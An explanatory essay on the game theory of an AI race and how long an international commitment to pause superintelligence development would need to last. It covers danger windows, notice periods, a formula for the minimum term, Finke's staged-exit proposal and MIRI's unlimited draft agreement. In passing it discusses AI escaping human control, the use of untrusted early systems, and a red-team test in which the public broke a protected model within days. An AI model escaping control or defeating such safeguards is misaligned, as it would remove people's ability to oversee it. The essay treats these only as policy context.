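# How long a commitment must bind to end an AI race

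## What a commitment has to prevent, and why its length matters

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up their work on advanced AI because each fears that a rival will finish first. Most people in the debate take the finish line to be superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Many of the people racing say they would rather slow down, because they fear losing control of the systems they build and doubt that governments can keep up. They could agree to stop or slow down together, but they worry that somebody would break the agreement and win. This is why there is interest in commitments that a party cannot drop at will, whether they are enforced by law, sanctions, hardware or automated systems. Any commitment needs a length, and there are arguments for two years, for twenty years and for making it permanent.

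### Why rivals who would like to stop keep going

Suppose two states, A and B, can each build superintelligence, and each can choose to stop or race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the numbers below to present the case for racing, which it then rejects. Higher numbers are better for the state that gets them.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
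| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stops, A gets 3 for stopping and 4 for racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 0 for stopping and 2 for racing, so A still races. B faces the same payoffs, so both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes. Racing alone is best, followed by stopping together, racing together, and stopping alone. Companies can face the same dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the American AI laboratories in July 2026.

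The most debatable payoff in the table is the 4 that A gets by racing while B stops. A state that wins the race may find that it has built something it cannot control, which would make winning worth much less. If the 4 is lowered to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does best by stopping if B stops (3 against 2.5) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). There are then two stable outcomes, both stopping and both racing, and A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better only when p is above 0.8. With the original 4, racing is better whatever p is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence has this more hopeful structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

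Which table applies depends on what the two states believe about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how those beliefs affect whether each state pauses or races, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model varies how bad losing control would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain the states are that superintelligence can be built. When the states believe losing control would do little harm, both race, especially if they are neck and neck. When they believe the harm would be very great, both pause without needing an agreement. At levels of perceived harm in between, either both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will exploit it, or the leader is content to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the winner gains less,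 a pause becomes stable at a lower level of perceived harm.

What a commitment has to do therefore depends on which dilemma the states face. In a trust dilemma, it only has to make each side confident enough that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to remove the payoff of 4 that a side gets by defecting alone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that when a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states will change the relative payoffs. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on penalties, because a penalty has to outweigh the prize. It is a weaker objection to a plan that keeps the defector from reaching the prize, and whether such a plan can work depends largely on timing.

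### Breakout, response and the danger window

The table leaves out time, which matters because racing alone is attractive mainly for the hope of a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". By that definition, a state that has the best AI for eighteen months before its neighbours catch up never had a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the first state to build AI as good as the most competent humans in every field would get one. If they are right, losing the race is much less frightening than people suppose, and a commitment has much less to prevent.

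Suppose, though, that a decisive advantage is possible. An example with invented figures introduces the remaining terms. On 1 January 2030, A and B both stop training AI beyond an agreed level. In March 2032, B secretly starts again, which is a *defection*. B then needs ten months to reach a decisive advantage, which is its *breakout time*. A needs five months to notice, two to decide on a response and one to make it effective, for a total *response time* of eight months. A's response therefore takes effect in November 2032, two months before B would have won. If A responds by restarting its own programme in time to deny B the advantage, B gets the 2 instead of the 4 it wanted, and would have done better to keep the 3 it had.

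Two months is a thin margin. Better chips and newly published methods might bring B's breakout time below eight months by the start of 2033, and from then on a defection would succeed. Suppose better inspection makes A's response faster than B's breakout again at the start of 2037. The four years in between are the *danger window*, the period in which a defection could begin and yield a decisive advantage. If b(t) is the breakout time of a defection begun on date t, and r(t) is the response time on that date, the window consists of the dates on which b(t) < r(t). It can close because responses get faster, breakout gets slower, or rivals' defences improve so much that no lead is decisive any more.

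A commitment's *term* is the fixed length of time it binds before it expires or must be renewed. A five-year term starting in January 2030 runs out in January 2035, halfway through the four-year window. Covering the whole window takes a seven-year term, because the three safe years before it also count. Real states would have to choose the term without knowing when the window will open or close.

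### Lasting long and being slow to leave

B might also want to leave openly. Most agreements between states let a party leave if it gives notice. A commitment's *revision latency* is the delay between a request to change or leave it and the change taking effect. If A and B have agreed on twelve months' notice and B gives notice in January 2033, B stays bound until January 2034.

People often confuse this delay with the term, but a commitment with a long term can have a short delay. An agreement with no end date that either side can leave on three months' notice guarantees A only three more months of B's restraint on any given day. A five-year agreement that nobody can leave early guarantees five years on its first day, one year at the end of its fourth year, and almost nothing in its final week. More generally, if a commitment has term T and notice period L, a party that wants to leave at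 time t after the start remains bound for T − t or L, whichever is shorter. One proposal now in circulation is a draft agreement of unlimited duration, but that duration doesn't determine how quickly a party could leave.

How long a commitment must last depends on when the danger window closes. How long leaving it must take is a separate question, which depends on how much warning the other side needs, and so on breakout and response times. The commitment's total length therefore can't show whether a waiting period of 14 to 90 days is ample or useless. A notice requirement also restrains only a party that gives notice. If a state cheats in secret, the other side has to rely on detection.

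A commitment's total length can also depend on a condition instead of a fixed number of years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition to last until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a prohibition might last three years or a century, and somebody has to judge when the condition is met.

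### What length costs

One reason to make a commitment no longer than necessary is that people go without the good AI would have done while it lasts. Even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each unnecessary year of a stop would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Somebody who expects less from AI will expect a smaller loss, but it is hard to see how there could be none.

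A long stop may also hold back the research that would make it safe to end the stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing make this argument, on the grounds that researchers learn to control capable AI partly by studying it and partly by using it as a research assistant. Amodei agrees to some extent, and thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, whereas they can learn a lot from today's models. This weakens the argument, because researchers could still study existing models under a ban on building stronger ones. But the argument retains some force, because nobody knows how many years of useful study the existing models would support.

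A long commitment can also lock in a mistake. A commitment has to specify what it restricts, and nobody has settled what that should be. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has yet to agree on whether a "paced" developer is one that keeps its models below some level of capability, limits its use of computing power, or divides its resources in a certain way between running current models and building new ones. A thirty-year commitment written in 2026 would fix one of these definitions for the whole term. If the choice were wrong, the agreement might allow dangerous work to continue while forbidding work that is harmless.

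A mistake in an ordinary treaty does limited damage, because A and B can amend the text whenever both want to. Machine enforcement can remove that option. Suppose chips are built to shut down any training run above a set size, and the designers left out an override so that no government would be tempted to use it. Five years later, researchers discover that the threshold blocks valuable medical work and lets a dangerous new method through. The two governments can't change it, even though both want to. The commitment was believable because no person could stop it, but for the same reason no one can correct the error, and such errors matter more the longer the term.

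A term that is too short fails in a simpler way. If it expires inside the danger window, A and B have the same incentive to race as before, because the prize can still be won. The delay may be useful even though it doesn't change that incentive. Amodei argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

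### Where things stood in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that the companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not promise to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and by mid-September Leicht and Singer counted nearly 1,400. Also in September, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits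 among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Governments were less receptive. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", and President Trump showed no interest. But after a summit in Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain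 under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", though China's own record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence*. The most concrete result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said in that interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and no binding agreement between the United States and China limits how fast or how far either may develop it.

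## The case for a fixed term that outlasts the danger

If A and B did sign a binding agreement to stop, they could keep it in force until breaking it would no longer win the race, and then let it lapse. They would have protection for as long as they needed it, and they would go without the benefits of AI for fewer years than under a permanent ban. The argument for a fixed term of this kind has four premises:

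1. A defector can gain a decisive advantage only during a limited period.
2. After that period, defecting brings ordinary gains, such as higher profits or a somewhat stronger army, and ordinary sanctions can outweigh them.
3. The parties can recognise the end of the period when it comes, or can work out in advance the latest date at which it could end.
4. The commitment holds until then.

This general form is a reconstruction. Different people hold different parts of it, and some of them reject the conclusion.

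### Where the premises come from

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a "limited window" before whoever is ahead pulls away for good. He thinks any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in "the early phase around superintelligence", and compares the problem to nuclear disarmament. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild could have threatened the other with overwhelming force. As long as a lead of a few months would be decisive, an agreement to stop short of superintelligence is like an agreement to hold zero weapons. By the same reasoning, once such a lead matters less, the agreement becomes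 more like the arms control of the 1980s, and ordinary penalties have a chance of working.

Aschenbrenner doesn't recommend a fixed term, though. He advises the United States to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. His window closes because somebody has won. The argument for a fixed term requires the window to close without a winner, which is harder to bring about. Something has to take the prize away during the term, because if A and B froze all AI development for ten years and nothing else changed, B could win by defecting on the last day just as it could on the first.

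Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, argue that competition over AI has no finish line. They give the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain unveiled HMS Dreadnought in 1906, but by 1908 Germany had four such battleships to Britain's two, and neither country could build a lead that the other could not reverse. If AI is similar, a defector never gains a decisive advantage, so there is no period of danger to outlast and A and B could rely on ordinary sanctions from the beginning. But Prasad and Welch think temporary leads can still be dangerous. If China drew level with the United States but did not expect to stay level, its government might feel that it had to act against Taiwan now or never. That danger would return whenever the balance shifted, so no fixed term could outlast it.

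An agreement may also have to be signed before either side wins the race, because the winner would have no reason to share. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power to a 20% chance of all of it. Such a promise would also make defection less tempting, since a defector would have less to win, but it has to bind a state that nobody else is strong enough to punish.

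### What could close the window

People most often propose to end a pause once researchers have solved alignment. Solving alignment would remove the main reason for stopping, but not the reason to defect. Without the fear of losing control, racing alone is again worth 4 in the earlier table, not 2.5. It would be safer for A and B to resume together, but each would also have more to gain by resuming alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that an aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

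Strong defences would reduce the prize for winning. If B's superintelligence could not disable A's nuclear forces or computer networks, B's lead might make it rich without letting it dictate to A. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement about whether such defences are possible. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think spies would soon copy whatever gave the leader its advantage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects a lead of a couple of years to be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent.

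Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough. Some technologies may always favour the attacker, and no fixed term can outlast a permanent advantage. They give biological weapons as a possible example. In other cases, defence may win eventually but come too late. Securing every critical computer system may be possible, for instance, but AI that can attack those systems will probably exist before the work is finished. A temporary pause could help a great deal here, because the defenders could keep working while the attackers' AI stopped improving.

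Another possibility is parity, where rivals have AI of about the same ability. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's proposals, includes the principle that several companies in several countries should reach comparable levels, so that no project has an overwhelming lead. A defector would then begin without a head start. Parity helps less if AI improves so quickly after a defection that starting a few weeks early is enough to pull far ahead. It also adds possible defectors. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what happens if Europe catches up with the United States and China. Three powers could then attempt a rapid breakout, and each would have to be able to stop the other two.

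A and B could also build superintelligence together. Neither could then win by getting there first, if the joint project included every potential competitor or could hold outsiders back. Each would still need to be sure the other was not secretly running a second project. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project among the conditions under which governments might lift their limits.

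### The shortest term that works

Suppose one of these changes gradually makes defection less attractive. Let V be the value of defecting to B, which depends on both the size of the prize and B's chance of getting it. Let c be what B loses by breaking the agreement, through sanctions, lost trade and damage to its reputation. If V starts at V0 and falls at a constant rate k, its value after t years is

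V(t) = V0 e^(−kt).

B gains by defecting for as long as V(t) is greater than c. The minimum term T is the time at which the two are equal:

V0 e^(−kT) = c, so T = ln(V0/c) / k.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the gain from defecting starts at ten times the loss and halves every two years. Then k is ln(2)/2, or about 0.347 a year, and T is ln(10)/0.347, or about 6.6 years. The gain is 5 times the loss after two years, 2.5 times after four and 1.25 times after six, and it equals the loss a little over seven months later.

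The length of the term depends much more on how fast the value of defecting falls than on where it starts. If defecting is initially worth twenty times the penalty instead of ten, its value must halve once more before B would rather comply, so the term rises by two years to 8.6. If the value halves every four years instead of every two, the term doubles to 13.3 years. Doubling the sanctions shortens the original 6.6-year term by only two years. A government that wanted a short term would therefore do better to work on defences and inspection than on harsher penalties, unless it could make the penalties many times larger.

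The formula also assumes that defection is most attractive on the first day. That may be wrong, since today's AI may be too weak for a defector to win quickly. If the value of defecting rises for three years to ten times the cost, then halves every two years, the minimum term is 9.6 years. The value might also fall suddenly, for example when a new defence comes into use, in which case the term only has to last until that date.

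Overhang works in the other direction. During a pause, computing power or known methods can build up unused, and a defector could put them to work at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among the ways in which a pause could do harm. If overhang raises the value of defecting at rate g while everything else lowers it at rate k, the value falls only at rate k − g, and the minimum term becomes ln(V0/c)/(k − g). With the same illustrative figures as before, the results are:

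| Growth in the value of defecting from overhang (g) | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years |
| 0.1 a year | 9.3 years |
| 0.2 a year | 15.7 years |
| 0.3 a year | 49.4 years |
| 0.347 a year or more | No finite term |

The term grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Once g equals k, defecting is as attractive in the fiftieth year as in the first, and if g exceeds k, it becomes more attractive every year. The parties would then have to limit the overhang, since waiting would not help.

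Choosing the right term does not ensure that the parties comply during it. For the whole 6.6 years in the example, defecting is worth more than c, so B would defect if c were the only deterrent. During the term, the parties need stronger enforcement, such as hardware that blocks large training runs or a response quick enough to deny B the prize. After the term, ordinary sanctions are enough, so the parties don't have to maintain the stronger enforcement forever.

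### Plans that expect to end

Several published plans propose restrictions that would eventually end, for different reasons. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would use that time to set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between them, and scientists would then work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The 20 years are meant for building something more permanent, and the plan does not depend on the danger passing by itself.

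The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. AI continues to improve during the delay, but at a pace closer to the historical one, and research is far more open. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project believes people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

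The group calls a full stop to AI progress Plan S. Its members' preferred version halts progress for at least three to five years, while governments plan a safe way forward, and then lets development resume more slowly than in Plan A. They favour planning the end in advance because they expect any agreement to break down sooner or later, and would rather resume under good conditions than in a chaotic new race. This is a different case for a limited term, because it rests on doubt that the agreement would survive much longer than five years, rather than on the danger window closing by then.

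The doubt is reasonable. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario writers' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, an agreement would have about a 65% chance of lasting the 6.6 years in the first example and a 36% chance of lasting the 15.7 years in the example with overhang. If more of the risk came early, the first figure would be lower. Longer terms cover more of the danger but are less likely to run their full length. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but a pause would delay that help too.

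Bostrom gives another reason to keep the term short. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence might save many of them. In his model, waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. For most combinations of starting risk and safety progress, the best delay is less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly but still fast enough for waiting to help. Bostrom also fears that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent, and a fixed expiry date would guard against that.

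These results depend on leaving out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer wait, and on assuming that somebody can choose the launch date. Still, they give an upper limit to compare with the minimum term needed to deter defection. A 6.6-year agreement might satisfy both, but a 15.7-year minimum is longer than most of the delays that Bostrom's model recommends.

### Five years, then conditions

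*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an agreement might end. It considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. Some countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, and the signatories have no technical means of shutting down one another's chips. A country that broke the agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. The signatories could relax the agreement in stages by raising the limit, or end it altogether.

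Finke found little guidance in earlier treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose, and most of their exit rules are for a country that wants to leave before then. Some have fixed terms. The START treaty on nuclear weapons was to last 15 years, with an optional five-year extension, but the Soviet Union collapsed before the 15 years were over.

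Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the signatories should be able to meet the condition only if the risks really have fallen. This has to hold even when AI companies are trying to meet it on paper and other groups are trying to keep the limits in place.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether the signatories have met the condition, using evidence that all of them trust.
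- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a country should have some way out if its view of AI changes, because otherwise it is more likely to cheat.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in other agreements.

Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and also expect it to bring large economic gains. Finke's ratings, with the most important criterion first, are:

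| Way of ending or relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
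| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions chosen later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit does badly on the criterion Finke considers most important. The limits would end on the set date whether or not AI had become safer, and developers who expect them to lapse can get ready to speed up. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy. The absence of incidents is easier to check, but a good record with weak AI is little evidence that stronger AI will be safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A global project might need more cooperation than countries have ever managed. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

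Finke therefore recommends combining a fixed term with conditions. The limits would apply for five years, during which the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the loss of the ozone layer before they knew what limits they needed. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster, Finke puts the limits first and leaves the conditions for relaxing them until later.

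Finke gives reasons for most parts of this plan but no calculation for the figure of five years. With the illustrative numbers used above and no overhang, the gain from defecting would still be about 1.8 times the loss after five years, so the agreement would end too soon. After seven years the gain would be about 0.9 times the loss, so the two-year extension would have been just long enough.

The rules for handling disagreement among the signatories may matter more than the exact length of the term. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume racing could end the agreement by rejecting the proposed conditions and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the conditions, which would make it harder for one country to block them. Alternatively, the limits could stay in place until the signatories agreed to lift them. But countries would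 then have no assurance that they could eventually get out, and Finke thinks countries without a way out are more likely to cheat.

### Ending on a date or on conditions

All of these terms depend on guessing when the danger will end, which nobody can do with much confidence. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues recommend preparing for a long halt, possibly lasting decades, which leaders could shorten if they later decided it was safe. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher illustrates the uncertainty with a car heading towards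 a cliff in fog, whose driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. That comparison is about when the danger begins, but the same ignorance makes it hard to say when it will end.

This uncertainty pushes the term up. Suppose A and B don't know whether the value of defecting will halve every two years or every four. The minimum term is 6.6 years in the first case and 13.3 in the second. If they compromise on ten years and the decline is slow, the agreement will expire when defecting is still worth about 1.8 times its cost. To be safe they have to choose 13.3 years, and if the decline is fast they will have waited almost seven years longer than they needed to. If overhang might grow as quickly as defences improve, they can't choose a safe date.

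The best reply is that a fixed term doesn't need a fixed end date. Like the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, it could last until certain conditions hold, so A and B wouldn't have to predict when that would happen. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would end in roughly this way. Possible conditions include a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. In *New report*, an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter complains that it lacks an exit plan. Another replies that the proposal creates an international body that could decide later, once developers can present credible safety cases (arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), and that anything more specific would be guesswork today.

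If the limits ended when certain conditions were met, governments wouldn't have to forecast how long the danger will last, but they would need a way to judge whether it had passed, which is also difficult. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and they might not want to sign an agreement that left such a decision to a council. A narrower technical test would be easier to apply, but an unsafe system could more easily pass it. In one test Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten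 within five days. A government that had lifted the limits because of the first result would have done so too soon.

These conditions also don't fit the argument for a limited term. Most of them measure whether AI has become safe to develop, but the danger window closes when a defector can no longer win. A condition based on the window would compare breakout time with response time. To measure response time, for example, inspectors could stage trial violations and time how long the other signatories took to find them and respond. This condition would be easier to test than one that depends on whether researchers have solved alignment. But the signatories would still have to estimate the breakout time of AI systems that nobody had built, and repeat the estimate as chips and methods improved.

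A and B could combine the two approaches by setting a date before which neither can leave and conditions that must hold before the limits end. The date would keep them from declaring success too early, and the limits would stay in place if the date came too soon. But if the conditions never held, the agreement would never end, an outcome that Bostrom fears and that supporters of an unlimited commitment are willing to accept.

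## The case for an unlimited commitment that is hard to leave

Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a halt that never ends because they think the danger has no natural end date. In the argument for a fixed term, A fears that B will build superintelligence and dominate A. Scher and colleagues fear mainly that whoever builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die, including the people of B. B could do that harm without gaining a decisive advantage, so better defences or a smaller lead would not end the danger. It lasts until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. They think that could take decades, and they set no date because nobody can say how long it will take. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt, so they don't ask governments to share their pessimism.

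Two members of the team, Barnett and Scher, had laid out the alternatives a few months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the paper compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Under that response, governments would build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and would then probably use it for a long halt.

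A short halt might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself, as some companies hope. Scher and colleagues think this might work for developers far more cautious than today's, but they wouldn't rely on it. AI capable enough to solve the problem quickly may be too dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the early systems, or be able to get useful work out of them without trusting them.

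### What a narrower halt buys

The halt would also have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they estimated that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In 2026, Finke put China about seven months behind, so the first estimate has changed little.

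These figures measure how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped, not how long anyone needs to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is four years away from superintelligence, and China is six months behind and moving at the same speed. If the United States stops for good, superintelligence arrives in four and a half years instead of four. The delay could be longer if China has been advancing partly by copying American work, but a permanent commitment by one country might still delay superintelligence by less than a year. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says that plans to race ahead and then pause leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

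A commitment's coverage therefore limits its useful length. If A and B sign for thirty years and a third country, C, can catch up in two, then after two years A and B must stop C or give up on the agreement. In a follow-up post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes to deny C the hardware. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all AI processors in a couple of plants, and three companies dominate production of the memory the chips need. If the countries that control this supply chain joined, C could not easily replace its chips as they wore out. Better algorithms might eventually make up for the missing chips, but MIRI expects that this would take many years for a country with little computing power. To slow this down, the draft agreement restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

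### Leaving without being able to race

Scher and colleagues' report includes a draft agreement, and Article XV makes the agreement's duration unlimited. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties, and it must give twelve months' notice.

During those twelve months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The state can transfer these assets to an approved custodian outside its territory or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

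After a state leaves, members can still use Article XII against it if it tries to build superintelligence. The article allows any member with credible evidence of such an attempt to take "protective actions", whether or not the offender belongs to the agreement. Except in emergencies, the member should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

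Suppose B gives notice in January 2033. Under an ordinary notice clause, B could start racing in January 2034 with all the chips it owned. Under Article XV, it would have no large clusters by then and no equipment for making more chips, and rebuilding them could provoke an attack. Disarmament would therefore make B's breakout much longer, as well as delaying its start as an ordinary notice period does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world gave up its AI chips and the means of making them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A single departing state could be quicker if it bought or smuggled chips from elsewhere.

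They don't propose that everyone disarm in this way, because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI. Members therefore keep their chips, so a member that violates the agreement might break out quickly. The long breakout time applies only to a state that has left by the rules.

A state that wants to race has little reason to follow those rules, since it would spend a year helping to dismantle its own AI industry. It could give notice and then turn the inspectors away, or give no notice at all. Turning inspectors away would at least be a clear warning. To rely less on the departing state's cooperation, Scher and colleagues suggest several stronger measures that members could add:

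- The United States and China could each install a switch in the other's data centres that permanently shuts down the chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

Disarmament also works best if nobody has trained a dangerous system yet. Inspectors can look for large clusters of chips, but a copy of a trained model is much easier to hide. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. Once it can, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

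### Would a state sign?

If a government signed this agreement and decided in 2035 that the danger had been exaggerated, it could leave lawfully only by giving up the chips it would need to resume racing.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to agree to this today. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, MIRI's head said the political will was lacking and argued for building the capability to stop first. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route where the two powers begin with joint declarations and chip tracking, then warn each other of large training runs, and negotiate binding limits last.

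MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that governments would sign such an agreement if they took the threat seriously enough. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Germany, or the truce in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that rivals can make large sacrifices when they fear something more than each other, but they are weaker evidence that the agreement would last. The essay acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and the Allies of the Second World War needed to hold together for years rather than decades. A successful halt would also keep more powerful AI from appearing, so governments might see fewer signs of the danger over time and begin to doubt that it was real.

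MIRI's other reply is that staying out would be worse than joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, while outsiders would face export controls on chips and bans on the AI services they sell. Outsiders could also face the same protective actions as a state that had left. This might persuade a small country that can't make its own chips to join, but it wouldn't persuade the United States or China to create the agreement, since there is no coalition to exclude them until they do.

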